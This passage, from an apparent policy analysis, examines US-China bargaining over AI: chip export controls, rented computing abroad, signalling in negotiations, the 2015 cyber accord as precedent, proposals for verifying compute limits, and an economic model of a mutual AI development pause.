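The rule on rented computing weakens Washington's leverage over Chinese developers. When a Chinese company trains models in Malaysia on Nvidia chips, American law covers the hardware and the data center's owner fears American penalties, so Washington could monitor the company and, in a crisis, cut it off. If the company moves to Huawei chips in China, Washington loses that visibility and leverage. Kessler made a related argument for H200 sales in January, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Selling chips keeps China dependent on American hardware but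 also helps Chinese developers train better models, and Washington has switched between allowing and restricting access within a year.

Beijing has a similar conflict. It keeps H200s out to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but the shortage led its AI developers to rent computing abroad, where the November rule could apply to them. The chips waiting in Hong Kong amount to about 800 times the rule's threshold. Admitting them could make up for much of what Chinese developers stand to lose, but China's own chip industry would grow more slowly.

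Other combinations fail for simpler reasons. Cutting allies off from Claude makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive, which increases the number of users Beijing could later cut off. A tougher blacklist makes new controls on rare earths more likely. If Beijing restricted rare earths fully, Western governments would have a strong reason to pay for the refineries that would end its advantage.

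How quickly each lever works is easier to judge than how long it will last, since that depends on what rivals manage to build.

| Lever | Holder | Main target | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States, with Taiwan | Chinese developers | Months, when they need a larger cluster | Some years, fewer if Huawei's chips prove reliable |
| Chipmaking machines and memory | Netherlands, United States, Japan, South Korea | Chinese chipmakers | Years | Probably the longest, if the holders stay together |
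| Rented computing abroad | United States | Developers that train overseas, such as Moonshot and Alibaba | About three months for existing services | Uncertain, with a disputed legal basis |
| Access to closed models | United States | Allies and other foreign customers | Days | Weaker after each use |
| Blocking distillation | American developers | Chinese developers' post-training | Weeks to months | Short unless every leading developer takes part |
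| Rare earths and gallium | China | American and allied manufacturers | Weeks, once stocks run down | Years, until others build refineries |
| Open-weight releases | China and its developers | Users of Chinese models | Months | Covers future models only |
| Market access | Both governments | Exporters and chip companies | Weeks | Lasting, but costly to the holder |
| Legal power over developers | Each government | Its own companies | Days | Lasting in China, dependent on the president and courts in the United States |

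## How do talks show which levers work?

A restriction can hurt Chinese developers badly without changing anything the Chinese government does. It gives Washington leverage only if Beijing would make concessions to have it lifted, and Beijing has good reasons to hide how much it would concede. Washington has the same reasons to hide how badly it needs rare earths. Talks provide some evidence because negotiators have to decide what to ask for, what to offer and what to leave out. These choices usually reveal more than what negotiators say, since they could say most of it whether or not a restriction hurt.

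### Why statements prove little

The political scientist James Fearon explained the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two governments that knew each other's strength and resolve could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. They often fail to find one because each has private information, meaning facts about itself that the other cannot observe, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A government that admits a weakness gets worse terms, and its rival knows this and discounts what it says.

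Beijing could have reason to either overstate or understate the harm from American chip limits. If it admits that the limits hurt, Washington may tighten them, but playing down the harm gives up an argument for relief. American officials don't know which motive is stronger, so they can't simply assume that Beijing exaggerates and adjust for it.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, someone who knows a fact sends a message to someone who then acts on it. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender can say anything, true or false, without expense or penalty, and the receiver can't check it. The receiver can still learn something, but only as far as the two sides want similar actions.

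Their standard example can be applied to an imaginary AI warning. Washington discovers a flaw in AI agents, and the danger is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Beijing wants precautions that match the danger exactly, but Washington wants Beijing to go 0.1 further. Beijing can't trust a precise figure, because Washington would inflate it. It can trust a rough message that the danger is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and would respond with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. If the danger is exactly 0.3, Washington wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If the two sides' wishes differed by 0.25 or more, Beijing could learn nothing from Washington's messages.

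The United States and China want fairly similar things when it comes to accidents, so each should give some credence to the other's warning about an escaped agent, even before anyone can check it. They want very different things from chip limits, so neither should learn much from what the other says about how much those limits hurt.

A costly signal is more convincing because a government that didn't mean it would be unlikely to send it. Fearon later distinguished two kinds. A government can spend something at once, as when it moves troops, or it can make a public promise that would embarrass it if it backed down. The most useful signal of whether a lever works is what the target offers for relief. In November 2026 Beijing said it was open to buying more American farm goods, but made this conditional on the tariff cuts that the two sides had agreed, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU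 celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026). Beijing doesn't appear to have published any comparable offer for chips.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An American official starts with even odds that the chip limits bind, meaning that Chinese developers would soon train much stronger models without the limits. A Chinese negotiator then complains about them. The American thinks there was an 80% chance of hearing this complaint if the limits bind and a 40% chance if they don't, since Beijing might also complain on principle or to please people at home. The complaint is twice as likely if the limits bind, so the odds that they bind rise from even to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

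Suppose that Beijing instead offers a substantial concession in return for relief, such as guaranteeing rare-earth licences for several years. The American puts the chance of this offer at 60% if the limits bind and only 10% if they don't. Because the offer is six times as likely if the limits bind, receiving it raises the American's estimate of the probability that they do from 50% to 86%. The same arithmetic applies when Beijing does nothing.

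| What Beijing does | Chance if limits bind | Chance if they don't | Odds afterwards | Probability that limits bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains at no cost | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Stays silent, though free to complain | 20% | 60% | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Offers a costly concession for relief | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Offers no such concession | 40% | 90% | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Stays silent after Washington rules the subject out | 70% | 80% | 7 to 8 | 47% |

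Each row starts again from even odds. The odds should not double each time Beijing repeats its complaint, because the officials repeating it may have been reading from the same talking points. Ten doublings would give odds of 1,024 to 1. Repetition is stronger evidence for Washington when Beijing gives something up to make the point, for instance when Xi spends part of a one-hour summit on a request, or when Beijing keeps one demand and drops others.

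On November 12, the state newspaper China Daily argued in an editorial that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. The paper could have published this whether or not Chinese developers were short of chips, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether they were.

The chances in the table also depend on what Chinese officials think Americans will infer. If they learn that Americans treat complaints as a sign of weakness, they will complain less, and their silence will no longer suggest that the limits are harmless.

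Even strong evidence that the limits constrain China would not show whether Beijing would trade anything to end them. On November 20, Bessent pointed to a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported. But orders are a poor measure of what companies want when their government decides how many chips they may buy. Prices for H200 servers in mainland China had risen steeply while Beijing kept many of the chips out. The most likely explanation is that the shortage hurts Chinese developers and their government is willing to accept that harm.

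### Why trade officials run the AI talks

The choice of Bessent and He Lifeng to lead the AI dialogue might mean that the two governments see AI safety as one more item to bargain over, alongside tariffs and coal. They may also have been chosen for convenience, since Bessent is the lead American official for relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the trade teams were already meeting regularly. 王智远 offers a third explanation, that Washington sees AI accidents as an economic security risk because they can disrupt markets and supply chains in other countries. Diplomatic custom, he writes, would have given the subject to the State Department.

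The two governments had other channels. Their defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The choice of trade officials to handle AI is more informative because these groups existed. But disagreement among American officials has slowed work on the two militaries' planned memorandum, and that could be a reason to put AI elsewhere.

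The next delegation lists would help settle the matter. If Bessent brings people who test models, the trade framework is probably only a convenient place to meet. If he brings only trade negotiators, and AI commitments begin to depend on purchases or tariffs, AI has become part of the bargain. A harder test could come when the trade truce expires on January 10. China's Ministry of Commerce hopes senior trade officials will agree on a further extension before the end of the year. If the truce lapses and the AI sessions continue, the two sides must value the sessions apart from the trade deal.

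A delegation's makeup also indicates whether its promises can be kept, and Bessent may have less power to keep his than he appears to. His department directed the new rule on rented computing, but the Commerce Department decides which companies go on its trade blacklist. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Bessent complained publicly about one such decision. Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, although the Treasury and three other departments or offices had wanted it to for months. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that Bessent can deliver chip licences.

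Congress may reduce what any American negotiator can offer. Lawmakers plan to use December's annual defence bill to gain more say over chip licences for China and to track licensed chips, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. Qiu Wenxing, the second-ranking diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, has said that Beijing will meet newly elected members of both parties. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, partly links this outreach to the possible new restrictions. The outreach suggests that Beijing does not expect Trump to settle the matter alone.

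### Beijing's silence on chips

Former Biden officials have said that in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials told them progress on AI safety depended on Washington undoing its chip controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who was in the room for the AI session on September 20, 2026, said nobody raised the controls there. Neither government mentioned them in its account of the summit that followed. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) gives two experts' explanations for the change.

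Kyle Chan thinks Beijing has become more comfortable with the existing controls because it has more confidence in Chinese chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. Paul Triolo agrees that Beijing is pleased with its chipmakers' progress, but stresses domestic politics, arguing that neither government could admit to movement on the controls because people at home would call it a concession.

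Greer's account suggests a simpler reason. He said that Washington had taken national security controls "off the table". On September 25 he also called the best American chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said the negotiations did not really cover them, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*. If Beijing knew it would be refused, it had little reason to ask. This is the case in the last row of the table, where silence hardly changes the odds.

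TrendForce's figures fit both explanations, because Chinese suppliers would gain market share if their chips were good or if foreign chips could not get in. Prices and training runs are better evidence. Chan's explanation would look stronger if Chinese developers stopped paying large premiums for Nvidia servers and trained their best models on Huawei chips. Triolo's would look stronger if Beijing raised the subject again as soon as Washington seemed willing to discuss it.

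Beijing's demands also seem to have changed. In 2024 it wanted Washington to undo existing controls, but Triolo thinks that in September 2026 it probably sought assurances that there would be no new ones. Beijing would regard new controls as breaking the truce agreed in South Korea the year before. One bill before Congress would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines. If Triolo is right, Beijing may have adapted to the limits on finished chips but still fear losing the machines it needs to make its own. A promise not to tighten the equipment controls might then matter more to it than access to more H200s.

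### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing on November 16, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi. The timing could have been deliberate pressure, meant to give Trump something new to trade away.

More evidence supports the domestic explanation. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the accusation. The businesswoman had led Megaspeed, so the scandal drew attention to chips rented or diverted through South-East Asia. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the rule, VOA reports. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of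 East China Normal University in Shanghai also saw domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments behind the rule, and called it hasty.

Officials had probably written the rule before the scandal. It is 132 pages long, a lot to write in a week, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal may explain why the rule came out that week, but not why officials had prepared it.

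The rule's contents don't look designed for maximum pressure either. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it leaves out commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A government that mainly wanted to hurt Chinese companies before a summit would have had little reason to leave out these systems.

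Trump's remarks that day also made a poor threat, because a threat works better when the target knows what would end it, and Trump named no condition. He described "two different views" in his administration, one friendlier to China and the other willing to risk a confrontation, and called both acceptable. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, said the public quarrel sent China an ambiguous signal.

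Evidence of bargaining could still appear in how Washington handles licences. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17 to obtain them. If Washington grants many soon after a Chinese concession, it was probably using the rule as a lever, even if it first introduced the rule for another reason. If it decides applications on security grounds and offers Beijing nothing, the rule is better understood as an attempt to close a gap in the older controls.

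China's reaction is hard to interpret too. On November 17 its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But Xi met Trump warmly two days later, and the farm talks went ahead the following week. By early December, China had extended until January its suspension of some limits on mineral exports to the United States, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

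Beijing may have been bluffing, or it may be waiting to see how many licences Washington grants. Its conditional wording lets it wait without breaking a promise. Countermeasures in February would support the second explanation. For now, its restraint is decent evidence that it values the truce, but little evidence of how much the rule hurts.

### Talks after the distillation charge

On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day, and He Lifeng still met Bessent on September 20. 王智远 takes this as a sign that both governments can discuss accidents without bringing up the accusations. He adds that none of the six companies had commented publicly on the dialogue by late September.

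Beijing's attendance also has less encouraging explanations. The advisory imposed no penalty, so Beijing lost little by ignoring it and had tariff cuts to gain by attending. Chinese officials may also have come hoping to prevent a penalty, such as the addition of the six companies to the trade blacklist. In that case, their attendance would show that the threat had some effect.

An American step that hurt China, such as blacklisting the companies, would help distinguish these explanations. If He still came, that would show Beijing wants the talks despite the harm. If he stayed away, Beijing's tolerance in September would appear to extend only to words. If Beijing had attended to prevent a penalty, it would probably also ask for assurances about the companies, and those requests might leak.

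November allows a rough comparison, because the rule on rented computing was a costly step. The farm talks went ahead afterwards, but there appears to be no public record of the second AI session. Beijing might have postponed the AI talks to punish Washington, while keeping the trade talks it profits from, or the missing record might have nothing to do with the rule. The missing record alone is weak evidence of punishment, but a Chinese statement linking a delay to the rule would be good evidence.

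### How this method can backfire

A government that knows its rival is watching can stage its behaviour. Beijing could leave chips off the agenda to look indifferent, or even leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to persuade Washington that US export controls have failed. That bluff would deprive Chinese developers of computing power every month it lasted, and a wish to protect Huawei is a simpler explanation for the same conduct. But a large state can absorb such a loss occasionally, so some doubt remains even when a signal harms the state that sends it.

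The method also works against the country using it. In July 2026 Greer told the Senate that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). In early December Washington was still complaining that Beijing had not kept its promise to ease rare-earth supplies. A Chinese analyst can compare these complaints with the American decision to suspend a major export control in 2025 and conclude with some confidence that rare earths work as a lever. Because Congress holds hearings in public and American officials argue on television, Beijing probably learns more about American weak points this way than Washington learns about China's.

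Searching for levers can damage the safety talks. If a warning about an escaped agent can earn a chip licence, each side has a reason to hold warnings back until it gets something for them. Washington also couldn't take back chips it had sold in exchange for promises about testing, and it might have no way to check those promises.

There is a reasonable case for linking some AI agreements to chip controls. China has little reason to accept limits that would hold back its developers while Washington restricts their access to chips, so a serious agreement on what companies may build might need to include some relief from those restrictions. Warnings about accidents don't need such a trade because they already benefit both sides.

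When a government tests a lever, the target learns which dependence to end first. Chan thinks the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, which has since made real progress on a domestic supply chain for advanced chips. A government can also reveal its own fears by trying to protect a lever. Sky News Arabia reports that on November 30 three American agencies warned that new Chinese regulations could create risks for companies that look for other suppliers or investigate their supply chains. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country. If the warning is accurate, Beijing is worried about losing customers, and those customers now have a better idea of where to look for alternatives.

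### When to leave a lever unused

Testing a lever makes sense only if the result could change what a government does. Greer has said that the best chips are outside the negotiations because they keep the United States ahead. If Washington would withhold them however Beijing reacted, it doesn't need to provoke Beijing to find out how strongly Beijing objects.

Testing a restriction can also sacrifice more leverage than the knowledge is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new restriction would delay a rival by nine months if it came as a surprise in a crisis, but by only three months once the rival had prepared. By testing it now, Washington would lose six months of the delay it hoped to keep in reserve. Market evidence, such as server prices, late model releases and the chips used in training runs, helps show whether an existing limit binds without anyone having to impose a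 new one.

A government should also avoid offering relief from a restriction when it can't deliver that relief. If Congress took control of chip licences, the president might be unable to grant them, so Beijing would have little reason to make concessions in return. The restriction would still do damage and might be worth having for security reasons, but it would be of little use in a negotiation.

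Holding back can also weaken a threat, because a rival may stop believing in one that is never carried out. Beijing doesn't have this problem with rare earths, since it has already shown what it can do and gains more from the possibility of new limits than it would from imposing them during the truce. A government can therefore keep a proven lever in reserve for some time, as long as the other side hasn't found a substitute.

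Neither government should ever use the AI warning channel as a lever. If Washington delayed a message about an AI agent attacking a Chinese hospital to see what Beijing would concede for it, Washington might find out, but Beijing would learn that it could not rely on the channel and would have good reason to treat the next accident as an attack.

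## Does dialogue change what rivals do?

Neither the United States nor China appears to have delayed an AI model, stopped a training run or given up a weapon because of their talks. The current dialogue began only in September 2026, so it is too recent to show whether talking changes what rivals do. The 2015 agreement on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is a better test, because a security company was counting Chinese break-ins before and after it.

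### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, made the fullest sceptical case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026). He argued that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. By his account, the Americans brought technical experts to the Geneva meeting and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recalled the Chinese side dismissing worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese team did include officials responsible for science and industry, so the obstacle may have been their instructions more than their expertise.

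McGuire also thinks China's history makes it unlikely to accept limits. Chinese military strategists have written that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China's leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Talks can do harm if Beijing isn't negotiating in good faith. Washington might postpone new chip controls to keep the meetings going, which would give Chinese developers time. McGuire estimated in May that China was eight months behind and thought much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, so on his figures a postponement would give up a large potential gain. If Beijing can win a summit or a tariff cut merely by attending, it also has little reason to offer anything on safety.

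Washington has mostly avoided these problems so far. It kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened the controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have done the kind of favour sceptics fear, by holding back restrictions on one company to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes talks but warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that they can drift into formal limits that bind only the side that keeps its word. It cites the 1922 agreement by five naval powers to limit their battleships, which Japan abandoned in 1934 after the others had spent years planning their fleets around it. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 before secretly building a huge weapons programme, while countries that complied believed the danger was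 under control.

A difference between the two cases weakens R Street's advice to sign nothing. Battleships are hard to hide, and the naval treaty required two years' notice to leave, so Japan's rivals had warning. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before defectors exposed it. This history is a strong argument against AI limits that nobody can check, but a weaker one against limits that inspectors can verify.

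McGuire wants talks confined to safety and combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, so that Beijing comes to fear American AI enough to want limits on it. According to VOA, he said after the September summit that its modest results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

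A weakness of his remedy is that a large American lead would give China more reason to want limits on American AI but Washington less reason to accept them.

### What supporters can show

Most supporters make modest claims. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a narrow conversation about testing models for extreme risks, since neither government can contain the worst kinds of misuse alone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) rejects the idea that diplomacy means accommodating Beijing. A government can use talks to tell a rival how it would respond to a particular act, which may deter the rival.

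American politicians don't divide along party lines on such talks. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the Republican senator James Lankford supported them, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected them to lead to intellectual property theft.

The best result supporters can point to is the 2024 Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times it was "a breaking of the seal." The statement shows that Beijing will endorse a limit on AI, but neither government is known to have changed a weapon or a procedure because of it.

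Sullivan's account also suggests that events may matter more than persuasion. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea in 2026. The earlier talks may have helped by giving officials something to return to, but they weren't enough on their own to sustain interest.

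### The 2015 accord on cyber theft

For years, Chinese hackers, many of them in the army, had copied American companies' designs and business plans. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for such hacking. Obama signed an order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions on foreigners who carried out or profited from this kind of theft, and by late August American officials were telling reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese targets. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent his security chief ahead to negotiate.

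On September 25, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage (Segal, *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*). The promise left a wide range of espionage untouched, partly because the United States wanted to keep spying too, according to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018).

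More talks followed, and by the end of the year the two sides had agreed on how to request help with cybercrime, planned a joint exercise for the spring and begun defining how to use a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. Britain reached a similar agreement with China.

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected were based in China or working for China. It recorded more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers thought Beijing seemed to be keeping its promise.

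The timing weakens the case that the accord reduced break-ins. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) dates the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Break-ins fell again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

American pressure fits the dates better, because the decline began soon after the indictments. FireEye listed the indictments and the threatened sanctions among the causes of the decline, according to SC Magazine's *China cyber incursions drop but more focused*. But Xi was also reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, and he might have done so without American pressure. Lawfare considered a combination of these explanations, in which American disclosures helped Xi by revealing hacking that parts of his state were doing without his approval.

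Some of the hacking may have continued under different agencies. American intelligence officials told Sanger (2016) that much of it had moved from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could argue that they were stealing national security secrets rather than commercial ones. The two are often hard to tell apart when the target is a satellite or ship design. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so a switch to more skilful hackers would lower its figures even if they stole as much as before.

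The threats probably did more than the accord to start the decline. The accord may have helped sustain it, since subordinates could be punished for breaking Xi's public promise, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of his reforms. CNAS (2018) found little evidence up to April 2018 of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, though more capable hackers kept attacking the targets that mattered most to Beijing.

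The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department indicted two Chinese hackers, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, for a campaign against companies that run other firms' computer networks. American officials said the thefts violated the 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking the promise. In 2021 the United States and its allies blamed hackers connected to the same ministry for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email servers.

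So a specific promise, backed by a credible threat, may have changed some of what China did for two or three years. An AI agreement would be harder to enforce in one respect, because if Beijing trained a dangerous model after promising not to, the evidence would be inside Chinese data centres. Washington could look for violations of the 2015 promise in its own companies' networks, where hackers leave traces.

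### From sharing information to verification

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours halting the most advanced AI development, describes in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) what rivals would need to check such a promise. They could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. Each could compare the locations it was given with satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. If they matched, it would have some reason to believe the next disclosure.

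The next steps are much more demanding. Both countries would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory, which is feasible while so few factories make them. They would ban training runs above an agreed amount of computing, and devices on the chips would show whether anyone was breaking the ban. If neither side trusted the devices, both could switch off their chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use the chips for ordinary work either.

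Barnett focuses on training because it is easier to detect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. A government also cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves many copies behind. Limits would therefore have to take effect before the dangerous model exists.

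Any fixed limit would also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length would take about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate. At the high estimate it would take about 28, too few for inspectors to find. His plan therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and checking compliance would require tracking and interviewing researchers.

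Military data centres may be the hardest part. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar unless they come to fear a catastrophe. So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed only to exchange views and warnings, and neither has publicly offered even a list of data centres.

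### Making restraint believable

Inspectors can report what a country is doing now but not how it will behave once it is far ahead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They don't propose that it slow its AI development. They worry that a government expecting to lose its independence might attack first, a danger that McGuire's maximum pressure could increase.

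Private assurances reveal little about a government's intentions, because a hostile government can give them as easily as a peaceful one. Spending money on reassurance is little better, even though a costly gesture often makes a threat more believable. Suppose Washington spent $50 billion to show goodwill. A peaceful government might pay that to avoid a war, but a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would pay it too, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. The spending would therefore tell a rival almost nothing about which kind of government it faced.

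A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. A president who broke one would normally lose trust at home and abroad, but a country whose AI gave it overwhelming power might not need anyone's trust. A later leader may also want different things.

Patell and Guest therefore consider having a country offer something valuable as a hostage. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a country that could crush its rivals might value victory more than the chips, or take them back by force. The US government spent November 2026 extending its control over chips abroad, so it is unlikely to place any in such a country.

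The United States could take smaller steps sooner, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike or having developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. None of these steps would convince a rival that was sure it was about to be crushed. But Chinese leaders probably aren't sure that AI could give any country the power to crush its rivals, or that Washington would use it that way, so modest reassurance might be enough to dissuade them from a preventive attack. Regular talks can help because they give each side fresh evidence of whether the other's intentions have changed.

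### A model of a mutual pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models what happens if two AI powers stop advancing for a time. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both are moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a step that takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. The follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader's ideas, so it slows down as those run out and therefore needs twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

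Each month carries some danger of a catastrophe, which Gan calculates as:

danger = (danger of using current models + danger from advancing to stronger ones) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of ordinary safety research raises it by about 1.03, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, the second source of danger disappears but the first remains, and safety research continues.

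Gan set the overall scale so that a leader developing AI alone at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, so the results below depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. They also depend on when the danger ends. Gan's main assumption is that it ends for everyone when the first country finishes developing AI, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world. The alternative is that each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own.

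| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends with the first to finish | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The pause lowers the risk under both assumptions, but by very different amounts. Under the first, the leader restarts with two years of extra safety knowledge and finishes before the follower reaches the most dangerous stage. Under the second, the follower still has to go through that stage, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast. The 79% and the 80% for racing rest on different assumptions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the pause.

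A mutual pause of 12 months gives 27% under the first assumption, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. Its advantage is that it can last longer, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken.

The second assumption strengthens the case for sharing safety methods. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause by the leader alone would be 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept learning more slowly but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 47%. Gan's model doesn't include the risk that shared methods would also make the follower's AI stronger.

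Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1 and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to restart the race, cheating is worth on average 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Any higher chance makes cheating worth less than complying, so inspectors can deter it even if detection is far from certain.

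However, the time available to catch a cheat shrinks during the pause, because both countries' computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. A programme would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 if it started after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper inspections or other safeguards.

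These results give some support to McGuire's wish for a wider American lead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's inspection costs no agreement could begin. But if the leader expects to win more of the race, the follower has less to gain from a pause and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader expected 55% of the control at stake instead of half, the agreement would hold for about 11 months instead of 19.

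These dates also depend on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be. When Gan replaces the milder risks in his example with those of the 75% scenario, an agreement is possible only between about the sixth and tenth months. Before that, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than race in response, and the follower knows this. If the starting figure is 25%, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

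### Calls to slow down

In 2026 the main calls for a slowdown came from inside the AI industry. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could support work on these tools without yet deciding to slow down.

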